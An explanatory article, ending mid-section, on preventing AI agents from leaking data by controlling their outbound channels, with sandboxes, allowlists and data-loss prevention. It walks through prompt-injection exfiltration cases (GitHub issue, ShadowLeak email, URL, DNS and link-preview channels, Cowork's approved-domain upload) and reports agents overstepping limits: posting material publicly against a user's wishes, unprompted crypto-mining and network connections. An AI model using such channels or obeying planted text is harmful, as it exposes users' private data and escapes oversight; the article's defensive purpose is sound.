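# Overseeing AI agents by controlling the data they send out

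## What it means to oversee an agent by its outbound data

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result until it has finished a task. Companies now connect agents to mailboxes, file stores, code repositories and the web, so a single program can both read private material and send it out. An outsider may trick the agent into handing over a document, or the agent may attach the wrong one by mistake.

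People who run agents can guard against this in two broad ways. They can judge the purpose of each action and stop the ones that do not serve what the user wanted, or they can control outbound data flow, which security engineers call egress. This means any transfer of information from the agent's environment to someone who did not already have it. A message to a colleague at the next desk is outbound if it contains something the colleague had not seen, even if it stays inside the company's network.

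### The agent loop

Take an office assistant that works for an employee called Alex. It can read Alex's mail, search the web, edit files and send messages, and Alex has asked it to deal with the unanswered emails in the inbox. (The scenario adapts one in Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, an engineering post about securing agents.) Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe the loop that an assistant of this kind runs:

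1. The application, meaning the ordinary software around the model, sends the model the conversation so far and a description of the available tools.
2. The model writes either a final answer to Alex or a tool call, which is a request that the application carry out an action such as opening an email.
3. The application reads the request and runs it.
4. The application adds the result to the conversation and returns to step 1.

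The model can only request that an email be sent, by writing text in a format that the application recognises. Costa and colleagues point out that the application is responsible for deciding whether to run that request. A developer can therefore put a check between steps 2 and 3. The check might be a fixed rule, a second model or a person. A fixed rule still works no matter how badly the model has misread the situation, provided that every action with outside effects passes through it.

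That proviso is harder to meet than it looks. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, divide tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something. Checking only the execution tools is not enough, because retrieval can also send data out. As Costa and colleagues note, a web search has effects that outsiders can observe, because the request reaches somebody else's server. If Alex's assistant searches for a phrase it copied from a confidential memo, it sends part of the memo to that server.

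### Sources, sinks and planted instructions

A source is a place where data enters the agent, and a sink is an action through which data can leave or do harm. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) applies these older security terms to attacks on agents, in which the attacker needs a source to influence the agent and a sink to turn that influence into damage. Alex's inbox is a source, the tool that sends messages is a sink, and web search is both.

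Two properties of the data matter here: confidentiality, which concerns who may read it, and integrity, which concerns whether it comes from a trusted source. These vary independently. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a search of a corporate database returns confidential, trusted data, while a search of the public web returns public, untrusted data. Email is awkward because a message from a stranger can be both private to Alex and untrustworthy.

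Integrity matters because of prompt injection, in which someone tries to make the agent do something its user did not ask for by planting instructions in material it will read. Before each query, the application joins the whole conversation into one string of text, including Alex's request and the contents of every opened email. Nothing in that string guarantees that the model will treat an email as material to read rather than instructions to follow.

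The planted text does not have to look like an attack. OpenAI reproduces an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, but mentions in passing that the recipient's assistant has full authorisation to fetch an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the email worked half the time when the user asked for research on the day's emails. OpenAI compares such messages to the social engineering that fraudsters use on people, and argues that filtering inputs cannot be the only defence.

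### The GitHub case

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) shows how these parts combine. GitHub is a site where programmers store code in public and private repositories. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools, and GitHub's MCP server lets an agent work with those repositories on a user's behalf. Anyone with an account can file an issue (a bug report or request) on a public repository.

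The researchers, who work for a security company, set up a demonstration account with a public repository holding a Pacman game and several private repositories holding personal projects. They filed an issue on the public repository that contained instructions to add information about the author. The account's owner asked Claude 4 Opus, running in Claude Desktop, to look at the open issues. The agent read the planted instructions, opened the private repositories and put what it found into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anyone could read it. The pull request included the name of a private project, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

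The agent used permissions its user had granted, and every tool worked as its makers intended, so Invariant Labs called this a flaw in how people assemble agents and said GitHub could not fix it by patching the server alone. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, but the researchers observed that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. GitHub (2025) later began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for credentials such as access tokens. This closes off a serious kind of leak, but a scan for credentials won't detect a sentence about someone's salary.

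The leak depended on three conditions holding together:

- the agent had access to private data;
- it read content that an outsider could write;
- it had a way to send information where the outsider could see it.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) gave the combination the name now used in the field. This attack fails if any one of the conditions is missing. An agent that cannot open the private repositories cannot leak their contents. If the agent cannot post publicly, it may still obey the planted text, but the attacker gets no data.

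Willison also listed fourteen similar earlier exploits against products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Slack and others between April 2023 and February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them quickly, usually by closing the route the data took out. That is decent evidence that companies find the third condition the easiest to remove. It is weaker evidence about agents that users assemble themselves, because someone who connects a mail tool from one supplier to a web tool from another can recreate all three conditions, and neither supplier can prevent it.

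Invariant Labs proposed a rule that lets an agent access only one repository per session. The rule would have stopped Invariant's own attack, because the agent could not have opened a private repository after reading the public issue. It works even if no one recognises the issue as malicious, but it also blocks every legitimate task that needs more than one repository.

### Three causes of a leak

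The three conditions describe an attack, but data can leak without an attacker if an agent has private data and a way to send it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the safety checks in the company's coding agent, lists four reasons why an agent might act dangerously: planted instructions, honest mistakes, overeagerness (taking more initiative than the user would approve) and a goal of its own. For leaks, it makes sense to count overeagerness as an honest mistake, since in both cases the agent is trying to do the job it was given. That leaves three cases: an agent hijacked by planted instructions, as in the GitHub case; an agent that makes a mistake; and an agent that pursues its own goal.

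The assistant can easily leak data even when all the people involved behave properly. Priya has emailed Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't cleared to see them early, has also emailed Alex. The assistant reads both emails before drafting replies, so it may include Priya's figures in its reply to Marco.

Mistakes of this sort have already happened inside large AI companies. The Information reported that in March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an agent to analyse a colleague's technical question, and the agent posted a reply on an internal forum without approval. This reportedly led to sensitive company and user data being exposed to employees who were not authorised to see it. A Meta spokesperson confirmed the incident and said that no user data had been mishandled. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes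 an earlier version of the model that was preparing technical material for a member of staff and posted it on a public GitHub page, against that person's wishes. After investigating this and similar incidents, Anthropic was fairly confident that the model had been taking reckless shortcuts on the task and had no hidden aim.

Evidence for agents with goals of their own is weaker and harder to interpret. Anthropic wrote in its account of auto mode that it did not currently see this in practice. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on a coding agent called ROME, describes how the agent opened a connection from a training server to an outside address and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency, although no prompt had asked for either. The developers considered this a side effect of training by trial and error. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing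 AI models, and according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the company did not know for a week. Whether "goal" is the right word in either case is debatable. But the ROME developers could tell that something was wrong without knowing the agent's motives, because a firewall raised alerts about suspicious network traffic. They matched the alerts to the agent's tool calls only afterwards.

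Any action an agent can take at its user's request can also result from a model's mistake or an attacker's planted text, so Microsoft advises designers to plan for all three.

### What an overseer has to know

After an agent requests an action and before the action runs, an overseer can examine either the intent behind it or the flow of data it would cause. Judging intent requires different knowledge from judging data flow.

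To judge intent, an overseer must know what the user asked for, what the action will do, and whether the request covers it. Anthropic's auto mode gives this job to a second model. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Anthropic announced in August 2026 that auto mode would be the default on most plans. The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that the agent cannot persuade the second model to approve an action, and removes the results of tool calls because they can contain planted instructions.

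Before the launch, Anthropic tested the system on a small sample of 52 overeager actions from its employees' real sessions, and the system let 17% of them through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the second model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For instance, a user had said "clean up the PR", and the model took this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

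Judging a data flow requires knowing who may read the data, who will receive it, and which actions can send it out. The user's wishes matter only when someone wants an exception. In Alex's case, software that tracks each email's permitted readers can determine that Marco may not read a reply that draws on Priya's figures, and can hold the reply back. An overseer that judges intent could easily approve the reply, because Alex asked for Marco to be answered. If that overseer works as auto mode does, without seeing the results of tool calls, it has no record that the figures came from Priya's email.

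The flow check has its own limits. It will flag the assistant for sending Marco the numbers even if Alex has decided to share them. It also won't catch the assistant deleting half of Alex's files, because deleting them sends no data out.

Some products already use both kinds of check. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a browser agent in which one model vetoes actions that do not serve the user's stated goal, while a separate mechanism limits which sites the agent may read from and which it may type or click on. Data from the readable sites can go only to the writable ones. Google's first release kept a single list of sites open to both reading and writing. In either version, when the agent tries to visit an unlisted site, a variant of the vetoing model decides whether the site is relevant to the task, so the limit on data flow depends partly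 on a judgement of purpose.

For an agent like Alex's, it is an open question whether people can establish what Alex meant more reliably than they can establish who may read each piece of data, who will receive it, and by what routes it can leave.

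## Finding the outbound channels and restricting where the agent can connect

The first step is to find every route by which data can leave, because a check on one route does not stop data from leaving by another. Agents usually have more routes than their list of tools suggests. Imam (2026), in *Control where your hosted agent connects with network egress*, describes an invoice agent on Foundry, Microsoft's service for hosting agents, that needs only two outside services, one for looking up vendors and one for checking payments. But the agent might read a document containing an unfamiliar upload link, or its developers might add a software library that contacts a site they did not expect. Data could leave through either connection, even though neither is in the list of tools.

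### Taking the inventory

Someone who wants a full list of channels can work through the agent in this order:

1. List every tool the agent can call and every program those tools can start.
2. Add whatever the surrounding software sends automatically, such as requests for images, link previews and site names.
3. For each entry, write down what data could go out and who could read it, including whoever runs the server at the other end.
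4. Find a point that the data must pass on its way out, where a check could sit.
5. Run the agent on ordinary tasks with invented data, record its connections, and add any that the list lacks.

The automatic channels in step 2 are the easiest to miss, and most of them work through web addresses. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that requesting a page sends the site the page's full address, which sites commonly log. An attacker can therefore trick an agent into requesting an address that ends with, say, Alex's salary, and then read the salary in the log. This works even if the page is blank, and the request may happen in the background when the software loads an image or previews a link.

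A user or reviewer who reads only an agent's replies will rarely notice that it has sent data to an attacker. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on a small open model, Qwen2.5 7B, with secret data in its context. The agent was asked to summarise web pages containing planted instructions, and in 423 of 480 runs it sent a request to a server standing in for the attacker's. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary it gave the user looked harmless. In 120 runs on ordinary pages, it never contacted that server. The researchers made the attack easy by placing the secret in plain view and giving the model a minimal prompt, so the success rate may be lower for commercial products.

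Link previews leak data in a similar way. When someone posts a link in Slack or Telegram, the app may fetch the page to show a title and picture. PromptArmor, a security company, warns that if an agent posts a link with private data in its address, the preview sends that data before anyone clicks. The company found that OpenClaw, a personal agent that people often run through chat apps, is exposed by default when used with Telegram. Software that posts to Slack can switch off previews for its own messages, a partial remedy that Willison (2024) credits to the security researcher Johann Rehberger.

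Name lookups are even less visible. Before a computer connects to a site, it asks a name server for the site's numerical address. The owner of a domain can run its name server and read the queries it receives, so a program can send data out by looking up a made-up name under that domain with the data encoded in it, without connecting to a website. According to AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration*, lookups through the standard resolver in Amazon's cloud do not pass through the network firewall, so they need a separate filter.

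The model's provider also receives data. Anthropic notes in its documentation that prompts and the files Claude reads go to the provider whether or not the agent runs in a sandbox. An inventory should list the provider as a recipient, even if a contract already allows this.

The table below applies the procedure to Alex's assistant, assuming the company has also given it a command line, a code repository and some tools from other suppliers.

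| Channel | What could leave | Who can read it | Where a check could sit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web requests | Text in the address or the body of the request | The site's operator | A proxy between the assistant and the internet |
| Images | Text in the image's address | The operator of the image's server | The program that displays the image |
| Link previews | Text in the link's address | The operator of the linked site | The chat app's settings, or a filter on outgoing messages |
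| Search queries | Phrases from Alex's documents | The search company | The search tool, before it sends the query |
| Name lookups | Text encoded in a made-up site name | Whoever runs that domain's name server | The company's own name resolver |
| Package downloads | Package names, and anything an installed package sends | The package index and possibly the package's author | A proxy, or an internal store of approved packages |
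| Email | The message, its attachments and any quoted thread | Every recipient | The mail tool or the company's mail server |
| Shared documents | Edits, comments and changes to sharing settings | Everyone who has access, now or later | The document store's permissions |
| Code commits | Files, commit messages and pull requests | Everyone who can read the repository | A proxy that checks the repository and branch |
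| Third-party tools | Everything in the tool call | The tool's supplier and any service it uses | The application, before it runs the call |
| Other agents | Messages and shared files | Whoever runs the other agent, and anyone that agent can contact | The software that carries messages between agents |
| Reply to the user | Anything the assistant has read | Alex, and anyone else who can open the conversation | The application, before it displays the reply |
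| The model | Every document the assistant opens | The model's provider | The choice of provider, or a model on the company's own machines |

Connection rules can close or narrow many of these channels, but they do little to control email, shared documents and the reply to Alex. The assistant has to reach the mail server to do its job, and that server will deliver messages to Marco as well as to Priya. Those channels need checks on the recipient, and sometimes on the content.

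### A boundary that refuses by default

The usual way to control connections is to block all but a permitted few. The agent's programs run in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no direct route to the network. A proxy outside the sandbox makes connections for these programs and refuses any that the rules do not permit.

Anthropic documents a design of this kind for the shell commands (typed instructions that run programs) in its coding agent, Claude Code. On Linux, each command runs in a separate network namespace, a private set of network connections that does not include the machine's real one. The command can connect outside the machine only through the proxy, which checks the host name of each request against the permitted list. On a Mac, the operating system blocks all connections except the one to the proxy. The same limits apply to any program that the command starts. Programs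 that do not use the proxy, including most database drivers, cannot connect even to permitted hosts. This inconveniences people who need those programs, but it also prevents an agent from getting around the list by bypassing the proxy.

The operating system enforces these limits on the running program, whatever the model tries to do. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, a guide on a personal website, gives an example from Cohere, an AI company that was testing an open model from Alibaba. The model tried, without any prompting, to upload a test string to an address in Alibaba's cloud. Cohere could not tell whether this was deliberate or a leftover from training, but the upload failed either way because the sandbox had no route out.

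Lan and colleagues compared restricting the agent's connections with adding warnings to the model's instructions, using 30 runs for each defence. With no defence, the agent leaked the secret every time. Telling it never to obey web content reduced leaks to two-thirds of runs, while marking the web content as untrusted made no difference by itself. With both warnings, the agent still leaked the secret in 57% of runs. When the researchers allowed connections to only four listed domains, the agent tried to send the secret in every run but never succeeded.

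The zero is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers chose an attacker's domain that was obviously not on the list. A stronger model might also resist the planted instructions more often. But the allowlist, unlike either warning, would have stopped those requests however the model behaved.

A rule can restrict more than the host. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* describes a sandbox in which each rule specifies a host, a port (a numbered entry point on that host) and the programs that may connect to it. The proxy identifies the program behind each connection and takes a digital fingerprint of it on first use. If someone replaces the program during the session, the fingerprint no longer matches and the proxy refuses the connection. In one example, the code tool git can reach GitHub and the installer pip can reach the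 Python package index, but the agent's own program can reach neither.

Rules can also cover a web request's method and path. The main methods are GET, used to retrieve data, and POST, usually used to submit it. The path is the part of the address after the host name. Encryption normally hides both from a proxy, so OpenShell's proxy decrypts the connection, using a certificate that OpenShell has set the sandboxed programs to trust. NVIDIA gives a rule that lets the download program curl make only read requests to GitHub's API. This would stop curl from posting a file there, but curl could still put private text in the address of a read request. That text would go to GitHub, not to an attacker's server.

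When an agent pushes code, a proxy can check where on GitHub the code is going. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy that handles all git communication in the web version of Claude Code. Before attaching the real GitHub credential, the proxy checks, for example, that the agent is pushing only to the branch configured for the session. The credential never enters the sandbox, so code running there cannot steal it.

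These restrictions apply only to programs running inside the boundary, and in Claude Code many run outside it. Anthropic's documentation states that the sandbox covers only shell commands. The built-in tool for fetching web pages follows separate permission rules, and local MCP servers run with the user's full access. The sandbox is off by default, and on native Windows commands run without it. If a command fails inside the sandbox, Claude may ask to run it again outside, unless the user has turned that option off. Anthropic advises users who want one boundary around everything to run all of Claude Code inside a container or a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the real one).

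The boundary also has to limit which files the agent can change. An agent that can change the programs or settings on a machine may be able to plant something that later runs outside the sandbox with full network access. Claude Code therefore blocks sandboxed commands from writing to its own settings files.

### From an audit period to enforcement

It is hard to write an allowlist in advance, because few people know every host that a working agent contacts. Imam's walkthrough deals with this by observing the agent before restricting it. The developer of the invoice agent:

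1. writes a policy that permits the two services by their exact host names and denies everything else;
2. attaches the policy in Audit mode and observes which hosts the agent calls;
3. corrects the list and switches to Enforced mode, in which Foundry blocks the destinations that the policy denies;
4. tests one call that should succeed and one that should fail.

Imam recommends starting with exact host names so that a reviewer can see what the policy permits without interpreting a pattern. The policy sits outside the agent's code, so it also covers libraries that bypass the developer's own checks. Foundry's own platform connections stay open in either mode. When Imam wrote in September 2026, Microsoft offered the feature only as a preview and did not intend it for live systems. A separate Foundry feature, the managed virtual network, puts agents' outbound traffic behind a network boundary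 that Microsoft runs.

The audit log for Alex's assistant might show connections to the mail server, the file store, the search service, a package index and an analytics server that one of the installed packages contacts. The assistant can do its work without the analytics server, so that server stays off the list of allowed hosts.

An audit period has its own drawbacks. NVIDIA warns that OpenShell's audit mode for web requests logs violations but still forwards them, so an agent can leak data while its developers are learning what to block. Running the audit on invented data avoids this. The log will also miss rare tasks, such as a report that Alex produces once a year. And if someone plants instructions in a page during the audit, the attacker's server will appear in the log among the legitimate ones, so someone has to check why the agent needs each host before allowing it.

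NVIDIA instead suggests enforcing a minimal list of allowed destinations from the start and using the log of refused connections to find what is missing. This breaks more tasks in the first few days but lets less data out. For companies that already have many systems in its cloud, AWS proposes working in stages. They would first filter name lookups and turn on threat detection, then restrict access to cloud storage and route internet traffic through a central firewall, and only later automate rule updates.

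Testing the boundary matters because it can fail without an error message. The InsiderLLM guide describes a common Linux setting that was supposed to cut a program off from the network but let everything through when tested. It also describes a firewall rule, meant for the agent alone, that interfered with every other user's connections.

Once a boundary is in place, the software can let the agent act inside it without asking for permission. Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents*, by Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland, reports that sandboxed agents in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. About a third of Cursor's requests on supported platforms were running in the sandbox. Both reductions were reported by companies describing their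 own products, and neither measures leaks. They also count different things, so they don't show which sandbox is better.

Betts and colleagues found that when sandboxed agents did stop, they most often stopped to ask for internet access. It is sensible for the remaining questions to be about internet access, since a leak requires it. Claude Code's auto mode now handles many such requests without a person. Claude lists the hosts that a command needs, and the second model reviews the list along with the command. If the second model approves, only that command can reach the hosts, and only while it runs. Access is therefore brief, but controlling where the agent can connect once again involves judging why it wants to connect.

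### Where lists of trusted domains fall short

An allowlist works best when the agent needs only a few hosts and the company controls all of them. It is weaker once the list includes large public services, because the agent could send data to an untrusted recipient through a trusted domain.

Anthropic learned from Claude Cowork, its assistant for office work, that an agent can leak data through an approved domain. Cowork could connect only to a specific list of domains, which included the one for Anthropic's own programming interface, where any customer can store files. Willison (2026) described how PromptArmor exploited this by planting instructions that gave the agent an attacker's Anthropic key and had it upload the user's files to the attacker's account. The check allowed the upload because the domain was on the list.

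According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic responded by adding a proxy that accepts only the credential issued to that session, so an upload with anyone else's key now fails. Permitting a domain permits everything anyone can do there, so a useful rule also has to specify whose account the agent may use.

The same problem arises with any service that hosts other people's content. Anyone can rent storage from Amazon, so a rule that permits Amazon's storage service also permits an attacker's storage. AWS recommends a policy that blocks storage outside the customer's own organisation. For GitHub, a rule can permit only a named repository, as Anthropic's git proxy does. Such a rule would not have stopped the leak in the Invariant Labs attack, because the agent posted to the public repository it had been asked to work on.

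Lists of approved domains also go out of date. Salesforce's software would load images only from approved domains, but one of those domains had expired. Security researchers registered it and, as Willison recounts, showed that they could make Salesforce's AI send customers' email addresses to their server. Salesforce corrected the list afterwards. Someone has to be responsible for the list and remove domains that the company no longer controls.

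OpenAI raises a further problem with redirects, which automatically send visitors from one address to another. If the software checks only the address in the original link, an attacker can use a trusted site to send the agent to an address the check would have blocked. A proxy that handles every connection is less vulnerable, because following the redirect means making a new request, which the proxy can also refuse. But Anthropic warns that Claude Code's proxy, by default, relies on the host name a program gives it and does not look inside encrypted traffic. A program may therefore be able to name a permitted site and reach a different one. Decrypting the traffic, as OpenShell does, makes that harder, but it also lets the proxy read everything that passes through, including passwords.

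It is hard to write a list of allowed sites for an agent that browses the open web, because people visit far more sites than anyone could review. OpenAI found that strict lists can produce frequent warnings and false alarms, and people who see many warnings learn to click through them without thinking. Alex's company could probably list every host that the assistant needs for email and files, but not every site that might help answer a question in one of the emails.

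### Fetching only addresses that are already public

OpenAI's alternative, which it described in January 2026, changes what the software checks. The software no longer asks whether a site is reputable. It asks whether the exact address has already appeared in public, independently of any user's conversation. The check works as follows:

1. A crawler, a program that follows links across the web as a search engine does, records the addresses of public pages. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
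2. When the agent wants to fetch an address automatically, the software looks for an exact match in the crawler's records.
3. If there is a match, the agent can load the page or image.
4. If there is no match, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

Suppose an email tells Alex's assistant to open a URL on the attacker's site with Alex's home address added at the end. The crawler's records may include the attacker's homepage, but they are very unlikely to include this URL, because the agent has only just created it. The software therefore blocks the request, without having to detect the home address or identify the email as malicious. The same check permits an article on an obscure blog that no list of trusted sites would contain, as long as the crawler has recorded it.

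OpenAI says the check is meant only to prevent the agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the addresses it fetches. It does not make a page's contents trustworthy, since a public page can still contain planted instructions, and it does not cover data sent in an email, a document or a form. The agent can also leak a little data through its choice of which public address to open. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that this method had already got around an earlier OpenAI rule.

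The check will also hold up some harmless requests. A page published an hour ago may not be in the records yet, and a private link to a shared document should never be there. Alex would have to approve these by hand or use a different tool. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, Rehberger says he understands that ChatGPT treats links the user types as safe for the rest of the session. This is reasonable when Alex knows what the link contains, but Alex could also paste one from a stranger's email.

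Rehberger had reported this kind of leak to OpenAI in early 2023. OpenAI added a first check on addresses that December, but left it out of its Mac and iPhone apps at the time, and Rehberger later found ways around it. Rehberger considers the new design a significant improvement, although some ways around it still work. Rehberger also lists uneven adoption as a risk, since a developer who adds a feature may not know that the check exists. An inventory of every feature that can fetch an address helps here too.

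### When the agent runs on someone else's servers

A company can put a proxy in front of an agent only if it controls the network on which the agent runs. Companies lack that control over Deep Research, a ChatGPT agent that can read a user's mailbox and browse the web to write a report. The security company Radware (2025) discovered an attack on this agent, called ShadowLeak. Hidden instructions in the restructuring email that OpenAI later reproduced led the agent to put personal details from the mailbox into a web address and request it.

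The agent made that request from OpenAI's servers. The user's computer had only its normal connection to ChatGPT, so the employer's firewall could not block the request or log anything unusual. Radware concluded that the employer would have found the leak nearly impossible to detect. The user did not have to click on anything or even open the email.

According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and OpenAI had fixed it by early August. Radware had not seen anyone use it in a real attack, but this is less reassuring than usual given the lack of evidence on customers' networks. The researchers demonstrated the attack with Gmail and thought it would also work with other sources ChatGPT could read, such as Google Drive and Dropbox. Until OpenAI fixed the flaw, customers could have protected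 themselves by disconnecting those sources, but not by changing their own network rules.

When a company hosts the agent itself, it can filter the agent's traffic. AWS describes agents that run in the customer's part of its cloud, where their requests pass through the same firewall and name filter as the company's other software. Foundry falls in between, because Microsoft runs the servers but the customer can write the outbound policy. The choice of product therefore determines how much of the inventory Alex's employer can act on. If the assistant runs entirely on a supplier's servers, the employer can decide which mailboxes and files to connect, but it depends on the supplier to restrict and record where the data goes next.

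## Inspecting what leaves: data-loss prevention

Connection rules cannot stop Alex's assistant from emailing Priya's sales figures to Marco, but a company can inspect each message before it goes out. Data-loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive material in outgoing emails, files and web requests, and blocks or reports what it finds. Companies used it on employees' messages long before they had agents.

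Recall and precision describe how well a DLP method works. Recall is the share of real leaks that it catches, and precision is the share of its alerts that flag real leaks. A method can do well on one and badly on the other.

### Patterns and checksums

The simplest method looks for text with a recognisable shape. A pattern for payment cards might match any run of sixteen digits. Order numbers can have the same shape, so the software also applies a checksum, a calculation that every valid card number passes:

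1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If a doubled digit comes to more than 9, subtract 9 from it.
3. Add up all the digits and accept the number if the total is a multiple of 10.

The test number 4111 1111 1111 1111 gives a total of 30, which is a multiple of 10, so it passes the Luhn check. About nine in ten random numbers fail. To filter out the random numbers that pass, many products look for a word such as "card" or "payment" nearby.

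Passwords and access keys often have no fixed format. The tool *Trufflehog* therefore searches code for exposed credentials by both matching patterns and measuring how random a string looks, according to *PHANTOM* (2026), a study of decoy credentials.

Patterns raise many false alarms in text that is full of numbers. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tested Presidio, a widely used open-source detector, on tutoring conversations. Presidio found 75% of the personal details, but only 25% of its detections were correct, because it flagged mathematics as identifiers. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026) ran two sets of patterns on a large collection of text and checked matches by hand. For phone numbers, one set was almost always wrong and the other was right about 30% of the time.

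Patterns also miss anything not in the expected form. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test of detectors for personal information, Presidio found 2% of partial mentions and 7% of disguised ones. It found 7% of the most sensitive items, while two language models found 74% and 77%.

### Matching known records and documents

A company that already knows which values it wants to protect can search for those values. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes how its product does this with a table of up to 100 million rows, such as a list of customers:

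1. The company converts each value in the table into a hash, a code that the software can compare without seeing the original value, and uploads only the hashes.
2. When a message goes out, a pattern picks out candidates, such as strings shaped like a US social security number.
3. The software hashes each candidate and looks for it in the table.
4. If it finds a match, it checks whether other values from the table, such as the customer's name or date of birth, appear nearby. The more it finds, the higher its confidence.

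An order number that looks like a social security number will rarely match a real customer's, so this method produces far fewer false alarms than patterns alone. But step 2 requires a main value that a pattern can find, so the method works for account numbers but not for a sentence about the company's plans.

Document fingerprints cover longer text. Microsoft's *Implement document fingerprinting* explains that the software analyses the pattern of words in a document and stores a hash of that pattern without keeping the document itself. It can then look for exact copies, or for partial matches above a threshold that the company sets. Adding a footer can prevent an exact match. Microsoft also says that fingerprints miss password-protected files, files that contain only images, and documents that lack some of the original text, among other cases. It advises fingerprinting a small number of high-value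 documents, such as a contract template or a patent form.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples to recognise a category of sensitive text. It can use the surrounding words, for example to give sixteen digits a low probability of being a card number when they follow "your order number is".

In *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, Hsu and Berlin (2026) trained a small classifier to detect twelve kinds of identifier and compared it with three larger ones. They adjusted each classifier so that it wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for any one kind of identifier. Recall on two sets of test data then ranged from about 40% to almost 100%, depending on the classifier and the kind of identifier. Their classifier did best in 11 of 14 comparisons, though it was much weaker in Hindi and Telugu than in European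 languages.

These results depend heavily on what counts as a correct detection. Hsu and Berlin relabelled the test data under stricter definitions, which required some evidence of what a number was. On one test set, their classifier's recall for social security numbers was 92% under the new labels, but the same output scored only 24% under the original ones. The false-alarm limit applies to each kind of identifier separately, so a company that switched on all twelve could see false alarms on as many as 1.2% of messages.

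### Decoy values

A company can also plant false data that nobody has a reason to send, such as a record for an invented customer or an access key that opens nothing. If this data turns up in an outgoing message, something has gone wrong. Security engineers call these values canaries or honeytokens.

Chauhan and Revankar (2026), in *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, give a simple formula for how often decoy credentials should work. Suppose an agent can see *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, an attacker takes one at random, and the detector misses a leaked decoy with probability *β*. The chance of catching the theft is then:

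*k* / (*m* + *k*) × (1 − *β*)

With two real credentials, eight decoys and a 1% miss rate, the chance is 79%. It drops towards zero if the attacker can tell which credentials are real, for example because a configuration file shows which key the database uses. Decoys must therefore look as plausible as the data around them.

In Chauhan and Revankar's tests on prompt-injection attacks, a decoy detector caught 30% of attacks with no false alarms on 1,000 harmless prompts. A filter that scanned the agent's output for sensitive text caught 55% but wrongly flagged 8% of the harmless prompts. Their prototype did not inspect tool calls, where agents most often use credentials, so these figures may not apply to agents that work mainly through tools.

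A decoy can reveal a theft that inspection misses. An attacker who steals a decoy key in scrambled form will still try to use it, and a company that watches for login attempts with that key will learn of the theft.

### Where to inspect

DLP software on the network can read encrypted traffic only if a proxy decrypts it first, as NVIDIA's OpenShell does. Decryption takes processing time, and some programs reject the proxy's certificate and stop working. The proxy also becomes an attractive target for attackers.

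For many agents, it is easier to inspect outgoing data in the application, which can check an email or a search query before it runs the tool call, without decrypting anything. However, if the tool call runs a program, the text of the call may not include the data that the program will send. An agent with a command line therefore also needs inspection at the proxy, or tight limits on where its programs can connect.

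A company that already owns DLP software should check that the software covers its AI agents. Microsoft's *Understand how agents change your data security posture* warns that prompts, responses and tool calls do not pass through the channels that older policies cover. Software that does cover agents may still check data at the wrong point. For example, a Microsoft feature for agents built with Copilot Studio checks the user's prompt before the agent runs. It can stop an employee from pasting in customer numbers, but it cannot check what the agent later retrieves and sends.

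### Why agents strain these methods

Content matching works best when sensitive text leaves in the same form the company stored it in, but agents routinely change that form. Suppose Priya's preview says sales rose from 41.2 million to 45.7 million, and the assistant tells Marco they were "up about 11%". The reply reveals the main point of the preview without repeating any of its figures. If Marco had written in Spanish, the reply might not share a single word with the preview.

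An agent can also combine harmless-looking sources. If one file gives the total pay of a three-person team and an email mentions two of the salaries, the agent can work out the third, which appears in neither. An agent following planted instructions can encode a secret or spread it over many messages so that no single message looks suspicious.

Matching can also block legitimate work, because many tool calls are supposed to carry sensitive data. A payroll tool needs bank details, so a rule that blocks bank details would stop it from working. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), a proposal for securing agents on scientific computers, argues that DLP was not designed for hijacked agents that send data through a legitimate encrypted service. Inspection has to determine whether the recipient should have the data, and the text of the message often doesn't contain enough information to do that.

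Agents make the problem worse by sending more than a tool needs. In *ToolMinimize*, Li and Xu (2026) found unnecessary private data in 81–88% of tool calls from three models. Telling the models to protect privacy reduced this to 36–76%. Li and Xu then added software between the model and its tools to remove or generalise unneeded details, for instance by cutting a field the tool did not require. Across 307 calls, this reduced their measure of privacy cost by 81–92%, and every call remained valid. Removing unneeded data also makes inspection easier, because any sensitive data that remains is more likely to be worth checking.

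### Measurements on agent traffic

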